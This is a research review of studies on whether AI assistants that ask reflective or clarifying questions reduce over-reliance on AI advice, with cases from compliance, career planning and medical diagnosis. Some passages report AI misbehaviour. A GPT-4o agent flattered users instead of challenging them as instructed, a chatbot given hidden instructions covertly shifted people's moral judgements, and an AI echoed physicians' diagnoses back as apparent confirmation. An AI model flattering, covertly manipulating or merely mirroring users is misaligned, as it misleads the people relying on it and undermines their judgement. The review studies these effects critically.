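The questions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and the people who answered them were not significantly more accurate than any other group, including those who had no AI. This is because the model was wrong about only two of the ten houses, and across all ten, people given questions repeated about 0.25 fewer of its errors than people given its recommendation but missed about 0.63 more of its correct answers. If these rates stayed the same with a worse model, the questions would lead to more accurate answers than the recommendation only if the model was wrong more than about 38 per cent of the time, and few firms would keep such a model.

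The over-reliance rates should be treated with some caution, because people who answered questions never saw the model's prediction. Tian and colleagues counted them as over-relying whenever their final answer matched the model's hidden wrong one. People must have made some of those errors on their own, so the AI's influence accounts for only part of the 54.3 per cent.

A third group received evidence for and against each price band without a recommendation. Like people who received recommendations, they were more accurate than people working alone, and they reported less effort than those who answered questions. Showing people the evidence on both sides may give them much of what they need to reflect without making them answer questions.

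An LLM devil's advocate is less selective, since it argues against whatever the user or the AI has decided. Reviewing earlier designs, Tian and colleagues object that these systems usually build the opposing case from their own analysis of the task without examining how the user reached the decision. A devil's advocate can also argue people out of correct decisions, as can any system that looks only for evidence against them.

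### Questions about assumptions and "what if" questions

Many AI tools now write a plan and ask the user to approve it before they carry out a request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested which questions help people review such plans. Their 214 participants worked on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, they saw a plan and a finished draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted fault (a missing step, a wrong step or irrelevant extra steps), which carried over into the draft.

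One group answered a question about assumptions by picking a step in the AI's plan and identifying the assumptions behind it. A second group answered a "what if" question by choosing the most important step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and the draft, and the researchers counted a missed fault as over-reliance.

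People who answered the assumption question over-relied the least, and those who answered the "what if" question over-relied the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment is therefore good evidence for preferring the assumption question to the "what if" question, but weaker evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Combining the questions brought no clear benefit.

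Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users only have to find the assumptions already in a plan, whereas to answer a "what if" question they have to imagine a different course of events and follow its consequences. In an interview after the experiment, one participant said the assumption question led them to recheck a step of the plan, where they saw that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material.

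Another difference between the two questions may matter more. For each step, GPT-4o had written a set of possible assumptions for users to choose from, while the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. An answer option such as "The AI assumes that all the reviews come from current users" would have given users a specific point to check. The advantage may therefore come from asking specific rather than general questions, or from giving users information rather than asking them questions, and not from asking about assumptions in particular.

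An appendix to the paper contradicts the main results in two ways. It ranks the groups in the opposite order, with the assumption group least accurate (33 per cent, against 52 per cent for the control group and 58 per cent for the "what if" group). It also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. The most likely explanation is that the appendix mislabels error rates as accuracy, but only the researchers can confirm this.

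### When a question makes people check less

Designers add clarifying questions to improve the answer rather than to make users reflect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that these questions also change how people treat the answer.

Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat, buying a car or choosing a smart lock. A brief listed three firm requirements for each decision. Half the participants received the AI assistant's recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions. Each person saw three recommendations, of which one met every requirement and the other two each broke one.

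In the smart-lock case, for example, the brief said the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the person would rather fit it themselves or have someone do it. If they chose to fit it themselves, the faulty recommendation matched that preference but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the fault by comparing the recommendation with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

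| Accepted without changes | No clarifying questions | After clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations | 39% | 52% |
| – fault in a topic the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| – fault in another topic | – | 43% |

People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. They also spent less time on each recommendation before evaluating it (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81). Most of the extra faulty recommendations they accepted were on topics the assistant had asked about, as if they considered those topics settled.

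Part of the increase is harmless. Without clarifying questions, the assistant had to guess people's preferences, and some people rejected a recommendation because the assistant guessed wrong. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent of cases when the assistant asked first. A stricter measure is whether people named the actual fault in writing. They did so in 38 per cent of faulty cases without questions and 30 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

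The pattern is clearer within the group that answered questions, who named only 23 per cent of the faults in topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 37 per cent of those in other topics. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment cannot distinguish between. Answering a question may make people feel that the assistant has understood them and that the matter is settled. Or they may see their own preference reflected in the text and read on without noticing the rest.

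A compliance chatbot could easily produce the same effect. An employee asks about the football tickets, and the chatbot asks whether the supplier is currently bidding for a contract. The employee says no, and the chatbot replies that the tickets are fine. The question makes the chatbot seem thorough, and the employee may be less likely to notice that the tickets cost more than the gift limit.

### Who benefits from questions

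Questions seem to help people who already know something about the subject. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, questions led to less over-reliance than a recommendation only among participants who said they were at least somewhat familiar with the housing market. The effect also appeared only among people with a university degree. This fits the worry that people cannot use a question when they lack the knowledge to answer it. Questions may therefore help a firm's newest employees least, even though the firm might most want to protect them from bad advice.

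The effect was largest among the 93 participants who called themselves very familiar with AI. They did worse than other participants when working alone, and also when given a recommendation, partly because they followed it too readily. When given questions, they did at least as well as the others. Perhaps people who feel familiar with AI are overconfident and benefit most from being interrupted. But each group had only about 23 of these participants, and Tian and colleagues tested for differences by five personal traits on many outcomes, so some of these results may be due to chance.

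Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a similar inequality with cognitive forcing, which benefited people more if they enjoyed mental effort. Designers can hardly avoid this when the remedy is more thinking. The result suggests that a question works as a reminder for people who are willing to check, but does little for those who would rather not.

People's descriptions of their own habits do not reliably show who needs help. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI, but participants as a group accepted nearly half of the faulty recommendations.

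None of these experiments tested people making decisions in their own profession. The house-price result gives some reason to hope that questions would help experts, who have more knowledge to draw on when answering them. But experts have already encountered most of the obvious questions, so an experienced auditor may find a general question a waste of time even if it makes a student stop and think.

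### What questions cost

The three questions in Ren's experiment added about 18 seconds to each problem, or roughly a fifth. That is trivial for a decision about a patient's operation, but it would add up to half an hour a day for someone who approves 100 expense claims. In BIT's experiment, the reflective version took no longer than the one that gave answers, which suggests that much of the extra time comes from having to talk to an AI at all.

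Tian and colleagues asked people who had used their questioning system whether they would rather have had a direct recommendation. Of the 102 who gave a usable reply, 75 would have preferred the recommendation and 22 the questions. Those who liked the questions valued thinking for themselves before they saw any of the AI's ideas. Those who didn't complained of too much information, and one said that the system "made me doubt my answers more". Creating doubt was part of the designers' aim, but the rise in under-reliance suggests that people sometimes doubted right answers at least as much as wrong ones.

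Shorter questions are less of a burden. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who answered questions about the plan did not report a heavier workload overall than people who only clicked "Proceed". They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not reduce over-reliance any further. The 12 people interviewed had tried the assumption question, the "what if" question and no question, and only one preferred no question.

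User satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs. People were more satisfied with the assistant that asked clarifying questions (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check it, even though two in three of its recommendations were faulty. A company that chose its chatbot by user ratings might well end up with one that asks clarifying questions but never asks employees whether they are sure.

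An AI can limit the burden of its questions by asking only when a question is likely to be worth the interruption. Tian and colleagues' framework allows for a quick test of this, which weighs the stakes, the time available and the confidence of both the user and the AI. They switched the test off in their experiment so that everyone would go through all the questions that applied, but it may be the feature that such a system needs most. With the test on, an auditor checking 50 valuations would get questions only about the one that looks odd, though the system would have to be good at telling odd valuations from normal ones.

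Another option is to have the assistant do some of the checking. Zheng and colleagues point out that an assistant can use the topics it has asked about to predict where its user is likely to be less watchful. It could then test those parts of its answer against the stated requirements before showing them. For example, the chatbot that asked about the supplier's bid could look up the ticket price and the gift limit itself, without taking more of the employee's time.

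## Reflective questions in ethics and compliance work

Maria buys office equipment for a large company, and one of its suppliers offers her a football ticket worth £90. Company policy allows gifts of up to £100 but bans any gift from a firm that is bidding for a contract. The supplier is bidding to renew its contract next month, and Maria will help choose the winner. She asks the company's AI assistant whether she can accept a £90 ticket from a supplier.

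An assistant that gives answers might tell Maria that the limit is £100, so she can take it. This reply applies the limit correctly to what she typed, but it is wrong because she did not mention the bid. To get the right answer, she would have to realise that the renewal matters and ask again, and a clear "yes" gives her little reason to do so.

An assistant that asks reflective questions might reply, "Why do you think the supplier is offering this now?" The question could remind Maria of the renewal even though the assistant has no information about it. But she would still have to recall the ban on gifts from bidders and admit that it applies to her.

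In this case, the best assistant would ask a clarifying question, whether the supplier is bidding for a contract, and then state the rule. Reflective questions are more useful when the rules don't cover a case. Suppose Maria declines the ticket, and the supplier offers instead to buy shirts for her daughter's football team. The policy doesn't mention children's teams. If the assistant answers, it has to make its own judgement, which Maria may adopt without weighing it. Asking her a reflective question leaves the judgement to her.

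### Policy chatbots

At the start of 2024, a global IT services firm with 23,000 employees introduced Ethos, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about gifts, harassment, competition law and other policies. Radical Compliance's *AI Chatbots and Policy Management*, an article based on a conference talk by two of the firm's compliance leaders, describes the project. The compliance team gave Ethos the policy library and tested it for several months, first on one policy at a time and then with colleagues around the world. They limited its freedom to improvise so that employees would get clear and consistent answers. They also left out personnel questions because personnel rules differ between countries.

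One tester asked whether they could fly a foreign government official to Hawaii for $400. The chatbot replied that the entertainment limit was $500, so the trip was fine. A human compliance officer would have asked why the employee was paying for an official's trip at all, since it could be a bribe. Unlike Maria's assistant, this chatbot had been given the vital fact. A current model would probably catch this problem, but a chatbot restricted to looking up rules can still miss why a rule exists.

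Employees asked Ethos 3,300 questions in its first 18 months, about one for every seven employees and far more than they had asked before. Radical Compliance raises the possibility that some of them only want a record to show if something goes wrong. If this guess is right, those employees would have no use for an assistant that won't say yes or no.

The firm also had to make its policies longer and more precise, because employees now relied on the chatbot to read them. Staff no longer had to find the gift policy and work out what it meant.

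### Ethics on autopilot

In *Beyond the Brave New Nudge*, the management researchers Friedland, Myrseth and Balkin object to heavy use of nudges in ethical decisions. A nudge steers people towards a choice without removing the alternatives, as when a company enrols new staff in a savings plan unless they opt out. The researchers do not object to that example. Their concern is that people become ethically competent by reflecting, and a nudge works by making reflection unnecessary. One nudge does little damage, but employees who meet them all day get less and less practice at reflecting.

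They also argue that a reward can replace the motive it was meant to support. Their example is a group of Israeli daycare centres that began fining parents who collected their children at least ten minutes late. Late collections nearly doubled, because parents came to see the fine as a fee for extra time. The lateness continued after the centres dropped the fine.

The three researchers apply the argument to AI in *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Companies can customise AI assistants to steer staff much more precisely than a form or a poster can. For instance, an assistant might offer bonus points to service staff who keep a five-star rating, and the staff might then care more about the rating than about the customer. The researchers instead recommend "ethical boosting", meaning measures that get employees to reflect.

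This argument relies on an analogy that is loose in places. The daycare centres changed what lateness cost, but a chatbot that explains the gift limit doesn't change anyone's incentives. Comparing £90 with £100 also takes little ethical competence, so Maria loses little by asking. The worry is more convincing for the football shirts, where she has no rule to look up and must rely on the judgement she has built up. Even there, boosting is better than steering only if the reflection improves what people do.

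### Contemplation questions in codes of conduct

Many companies already use a simple form of boosting. Their codes of conduct contain contemplation questions, such as "Would the public approve of my decision?" Wagner, Baader and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Ethics in Action*, found that at least 59 per cent of the S&P 200 and 35 per cent of the Fortune Global 200 use such questions. They collected 727 questions and sorted them into five types by the standard each one appeals to. The examples in the table apply these types to Maria's football shirts.

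| The question appeals to | Example |
|---|---|
| Law and reputation | Would it hurt the company if a newspaper reported this? |
| Company policies and culture | Does this fit the purpose of our gift policy? |
| Universal principles | Is this fair to the other suppliers? |
| Self | Will I still be comfortable with this in a year? |
| Peers | What would my colleagues think if they knew? |

Companies favour questions about the law and company norms, but employees in a survey by Wagner and colleagues found questions about universal principles and personal values more useful. The survey does not show which type a company should choose, because a question can seem useful without changing anyone's behaviour.

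In *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations*, Baader, Egorov and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour in two preregistered experiments. Their questions were fixed text and involved no AI. Participants read short scenarios and decided what to do, with real money at stake.

In the first experiment, with 1,986 people, participants only had to read a question. This made no difference to their decisions, whether the question referred to themselves, their peers or the company. *Promoting Integrity through Simple but Smart Questions*, an early summary by Witt, one of the researchers, reports that each participant saw either no question or one of 15, and that a few of the 15 had helped. The later conclusion of no effect is safer, because testing 15 useless questions at the usual standard of significance gives a slightly better than even chance that at least one will seem to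 work.

The second experiment had 1,322 participants and required those who received questions to answer them. The questions again had no overall effect, but the results differed by moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Answering questions slightly increased the number of ethical decisions among people with a strong moral identity and reduced it among people with a weak one. Baader and colleagues describe the increase as marginal and the reduction as significant, so the evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence of benefit.

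In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, half have a strong moral identity and half have a weak one. Without questions, 400 of the first group and 300 of the second refuse an improper gift. With questions, 420 of the first group and 280 of the second refuse. The total is 700 in both cases, so the company might never notice that more employees in the second group, who were already more likely to accept, now accept the gift.

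When an experiment finds no overall effect, a difference between subgroups is less likely than most results to replicate, so it would be premature for companies to delete their questions because of one. But the overall result also gives them little reason to expect the questions to help.

### Why answering a question can make people behave worse

Baader and colleagues attribute the split to motivated moral reasoning, the moral version of Kunda's idea that people argue themselves into the conclusions they want. On this account, a question prompts people to look for reasons, and their motives determine which reasons they look for. People who care a great deal about being moral look for a reason that a decent person would accept, and may give up the plan if they can't think of one, while people who mostly want the money look for an excuse.

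This would also explain why only reading a question had no effect, since readers did not have to come up with a reason. If Maria has to write down what the public would think of the football shirts, she might write that it would look as if the supplier had bought her vote, or that nobody could object to a few shirts for a children's team. The second answer is plausible, and writing it gives her a justification she lacked before.

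In Leib and colleagues' die-roll experiment, only the advice to lie changed behaviour, which fits this account. The advice gave participants an excuse for lying, whereas a contemplation question leads people to write their own excuse.

The timing of the questions may matter too. While the second experiment was still under way, Witt described a design in which participants first decided without any questions, then answered the questions two weeks later and made a final decision. Participants who had first chosen the unethical option would then have had a choice to defend, so questions might do less harm if they come before a person has decided. But employees often consult an assistant when they already have a plan, so a test that asks the questions after a first decision may be more realistic.

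An assistant that only displayed the same questions would probably have as little effect as the printed ones did, and one that required answers might reproduce the harm. Unlike a code of conduct, however, an LLM can respond to the answer. If Maria writes that nobody could object to a few shirts, it could ask whether the supplier would have offered them if she had no say in the renewal. Baader and colleagues did not test follow-up questions, which might make a weak excuse harder to maintain or might give Maria practice in defending it.

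### What happened when an AI could follow up

The closest evidence on follow-up questions comes from career planning. In 2025, Serena Soh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some answered a fixed series of questions in an online form. Others covered the same topics in the same order with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, which could ask follow-up questions when an answer lacked detail.

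In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than those who filled in the form. The differences were small, with standardised effects of 0.08 or less. People in both groups wrote about 1,400 words each, so by that measure the agent did not prompt more reflection.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) then examined all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies to find out what the agent had done. In the larger study, the agent was instructed to ask "gently challenging" follow-up questions and not to automatically approve of everything people said. But it raised a doubt or counterpoint of its own in 1.2 per cent of its turns, and more than half the participants never received one. It praised or reassured people in 52 per cent of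 its turns, about as often after a reply of a few words as after a thoughtful one.

The instruction to challenge seems to have had no effect, because the rate was almost the same (1.1 per cent) in the smaller study, which did not include it. By contrast, 72 per cent of the agent's replies kept to a two-sentence limit. Nepal and colleagues conclude that designers should write instructions whose results they can count. They suggest giving a second model the single task of raising one counterpoint per session, then recording whether it did.

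This is the most serious failure for a compliance assistant, because motivated reasoning needs to be challenged. An agent that behaved like this one would tell Maria that her point about the shirts made sense and move on. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. A company could test its assistant before launch by giving it a hundred bad excuses and counting how many it questions.

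The agent did persist in asking people to make decisions. Each activity required one, such as choosing a goal or a next step, and when people didn't decide, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these repeated requests led to a decision, but people worded those decisions less firmly than any others. Participants whom the agent asked to decide more often also ended the study with more doubt. After adjusting for their initial doubt, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of requests went with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt.

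This is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, since indecisive people give an agent more occasions to ask again. Doubt is also less clearly a failure in compliance than in career planning. If repeated questions leave Maria unsure about the shirts, she may call the compliance department, which her employer would probably want. The danger is that she answers just to end the conversation.

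### Choosing what to ask about

An assistant that follows up also has to choose a subject for its next question. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an agent that makes this choice by counting. It sorts what a person has written into internal thoughts (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential ones (past events). For each category $k$ it then calculates a score:

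$$S_k = B_k + E_k$$

Here $B_k$ is the number of separate thoughts in the category and $E_k$ the number of details supporting them. Suppose Maria writes two external thoughts about the shirts, that the policy doesn't mention them and that the team is short of money, and adds three supporting details. She also writes that the offer makes her uneasy, but not why. Her scores are 5 for external, 1 for internal and 0 for experiential. The agent might ask about the empty category, for example whether anything similar has happened to her before. Or it might ask about a thought with little supporting detail, such as what makes her uneasy, which could well be more useful.

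The researchers tested the agent on 128 people who were facing a major decision in their own lives, such as whether to have a child or change jobs. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts alone. Half then talked to this agent for at least ten turns, and half to a simpler one that had the same goals but did not keep count. Neither agent gave advice. Of those who used the counting agent, 72 per cent agreed that its questions had helped them to combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 per cent of those who used the simpler one. People who used the counting agent also used more emotional and intuitive language, while with the simpler agent people moved towards analytical language whatever style they had started with.

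Tarvirdians and colleagues measured only the words people used and how helpful they found the questions. Nobody had to make a decision, so the results don't show that anyone decided better. The experiment also can't show how questions compare with answers, because both groups talked to an agent that asked questions. Ten participants complained about the lack of advice or said they had expected some.

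The agent would also need to behave differently in a compliance department. If a user says they are deliberately leaving something out, the agent accepts this and moves on. That is considerate when someone is deciding whether to marry, but Maria should not be able to stop it from asking about the contract renewal.

A small pilot suggests that an AI may broaden people's thinking more by supplying considerations than by asking for them. Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, asked 29 people how a company should respond to a product defect it had not fully disclosed to customers. Everyone answered the same written questions about who was affected, the counterarguments, the risks, and other ways to see the matter. By a strict count, people who had to consult a chatbot considered an average of 2.30 distinct perspectives, such as legal or technical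 ones, compared with 0.87 among those who could not use AI.

Most people in every group still favoured telling customers, as Choi had expected when choosing the case. The extra perspectives may simply have come from the chatbot's reply, and Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Using AI was optional for a third group, and six of the seven people who reported their choice did not use it. Many employees who could benefit from an optional assistant may therefore not use it.

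### Questions that steer

Reflection can move people's moral judgements in more than one direction. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. But BIT's reflective AI led more people to approve of pushing someone onto the tracks in the trolley dilemma. The effect may depend on what the questions draw attention to, so whoever writes them may have some influence over the answer.

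A designer could also use that influence on purpose. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the midpoint and argued for strictness if it was below.

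The average rating of acts that people had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The average for acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the persuasion, but the inference is weak because a person can notice persuasion and still like whoever is doing it.

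Another complication is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this drift because they concerned acts already rated near the middle. The researchers report additional analyses that rule the drift out, but a chatbot that pushed some ratings away from the middle would have been a better test. The conversations also had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted, so it is unclear how far a change in ratings would affect what people do.

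A company that wanted its staff to be relaxed about accepting hospitality could use the same method, perhaps by having the assistant ask questions that emphasise good relations with suppliers. The steering would be hard to prove because the assistant would never tell anyone to accept a gift.

### When people accept AI in a compliance role

Even a well-designed assistant is of little use if people object to AI having a role in ethics. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish two roles. In moral decision-making, the AI judges what is right, which earlier research found consumers dislike. In moral compliance, the AI upholds a rule people have already agreed on, as when a clothing company uses it to check suppliers for forced labour.

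Across five studies, consumers rated AI more favourably than human agents in the compliance role. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to beliefs about motives. People assume that an AI has no interests of its own, while a human compliance officer may want to please the sales department or protect a friend.

The distinction matches the two halves of Maria's case. The ban on gifts from bidders is an agreed rule that an assistant can apply, but someone has to judge what is right in the case of the football shirts. The results suggest that companies will meet less resistance if the assistant states the rules and leaves such judgements to people. They don't show that the assistant should ask reflective questions about those judgements, because the studies were about AI that upholds rules.

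Consumers also judge a company from the outside. If an AI rejects an employee's expenses, the employee may feel differently about its impartiality and reasonably suspect that it serves the employer who chose its instructions. Approval of an AI in this role is not evidence that employees behave better when a company uses one.

### Putting the questions to professionals

In the trials by Soh and by Tarvirdians and their colleagues, students and online volunteers reflected on their own lives. An auditor, bank employee, compliance officer or member of a clinical ethics team has to follow rules when deciding about other people's affairs, and often a colleague or client wants a particular answer. Neither trial shows how well a question-asking AI would work in those conditions.

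Some tools for ethics professionals give answers rather than reflective questions. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype for research ethics in the social sciences and humanities. The prototype produces a summary assessment of a study, checks the study against ethical standards and local law, and lists possible problems with recommendations. It also warns users that it does not replace human oversight. The same paper cites earlier tests in which LLMs missed crucial ethical issues but generally dealt with them once a person asked them a specific follow-up question, such as how to design the consent form.

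Medical teachers have long used Socratic questioning. *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance* (Sánchez, 2026) calls the case for AI questioners in medical education plausible but unproven. A system can produce questions that sound Socratic without improving anyone's reasoning, and a fluent conversation makes this hard to notice.

A trial that could settle this question for compliance work would need at least four groups of working professionals: one with no help, one with an AI that answers, one with printed questions that require written replies, and one with an AI that asks the same questions and follows up. Comparing the last two groups would show what the follow-up adds. The researchers would also need to measure participants' moral identity beforehand, because Baader and colleagues' result suggests that an average could hide harm to some participants.

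Sánchez raises another problem such a trial would have to deal with. An AI tutor works better the more it records about its students, but students who know this may be less willing to expose their mistakes. Employees have more to lose than students. Maria might admit to a friend that she would love to see the match, but she is less likely to type it into a system her employer can read.

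## Controlled trials with professionals

Professionals have experience of the work, and some have training in how AI systems fail. Both can help them resist wrong AI advice, and members of the public usually lack both. In trials, experience has reduced over-reliance on AI but come nowhere near preventing it. There is less evidence on training, because researchers have usually trained either all the participants in a trial or none of them.

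### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial held in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions, and was free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources.

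Half of the physicians had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other half had versions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which version anyone had received, then scored the answers. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

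| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The researchers' statistical adjustments make the differences somewhat larger than simple subtraction would.

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which everyone had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among physicians who read the faulty advice.

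On the same assumption, physicians still ranked the right diagnosis first in about six in ten of the cases where the advice contained planted errors. That looks much better than the public did in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people usually followed a wrong answer once they had opened the chat. But some of the errors may have been in other parts of the recommendation, such as which test to order next, and left the top diagnosis unaffected.

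The physicians were still susceptible to ChatGPT's errors after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether the training helped. It may have taught them to spot some errors, or made them more comfortable relying on ChatGPT.

A system in real use should also be wrong in far fewer than half of cases. If each wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points and one in 20 is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points per case. A hospital would have to weigh that loss against any gain from correct recommendations.

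### AI access compared with no AI

Both groups in this trial had AI advice, so the 14-point difference shows how much worse physicians did with faulty advice than with error-free advice. It does not show that access to AI harms physicians overall. Testing that would require a comparison group without AI, which the same team had included in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All 58 physicians who finished that trial had taken AI training. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources, and the two groups took about the same time per case.

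That 42.6 per cent isn't comparable with the 73.3 per cent scored by the physicians with faulty advice, because the trials had different participants and may have differed in case difficulty. The two scores therefore don't show that even an AI that is wrong half the time is better than no AI.

The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. However, physicians outperformed the AI in 31 per cent of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. Qazi attributes this to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seems to have missed.

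*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier American trial that found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4. In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand.

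If the physicians had copied good answers from GPT-4, they would have scored much higher. They may have rejected its suggestions, which would be under-reliance, or they may have asked it poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did. Goh and colleagues favour the second explanation. The scoring may also have given GPT-4 an advantage. Physicians earned points for writing down the findings for and against each of three possible diagnoses, and a doctor in a hurry may leave out findings that an LLM can list in seconds.

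*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which reviews these trials, suggests that LLMs may help more when physicians have had AI training or when the system is designed for collaboration. Training is a plausible reason for the much larger gain in Pakistan, but the physicians there who worked without an LLM had also been trained, so the trial measured the effect of access, not of training. The physicians in Pakistan also had far more to gain from a good adviser because their starting point was much lower, at 43 per cent compared with 74 per cent.

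Several of Goh's colleagues tested the idea of designing for collaboration. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the system then described where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85 per cent. Those who gave their own first scored 75 per cent, which rose to 82 per cent after they saw the AI's analysis.

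Everett and colleagues credit the design for these gains, because GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in the earlier trial. But their physicians may also have been better at using AI, since about 39 per cent of them used generative AI every week, compared with 16 per cent of Goh's. The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis also got a second look at each case, which might have raised their scores even without AI.

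The AI's second opinion was also less independent than the design intended. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first and 48 per cent when the physician did. The AI had apparently anchored on what the physician had typed. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could therefore receive the same diagnosis back and take it as confirmation.

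Among physicians who saw the AI's analysis second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. The researchers had planted no errors, so the 8 per cent is a rough estimate of how often ordinary GPT-4 advice made a physician's decision worse on these cases. Newer models would presumably do less harm.

A written case is also easier to hand over to an AI than a patient in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which some physicians received assessments from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of colleagues without PreA, and did hardly better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because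 copying an assessment would not change the notes if it matched what the physician would have written anyway.

### Radiologists with different levels of experience

Mammograms offer a better test of experience, because researchers can compare radiologists who do the same task at different stages of their careers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

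| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were less than 3 points ahead of the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right and 26 points ahead when it was wrong, though they still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong themselves. A hospital with a good system might therefore not notice how much experience matters until the system made a mistake.

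The figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct in order to establish its credibility. That gave the radiologists a fair reason to trust it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The radiologists might have made some of the same errors on their own.

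In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The typical reader caught 71 per cent of these (about ten) when working alone, but only 39 per cent (between five and six) with the AI.

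The set also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these cases with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it, even though following the AI would have led them to raise more false alarms. One explanation is that the AI gave each marked area a score from 0 to 100, and a low score can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on it when working alone, but two did so with the AI.

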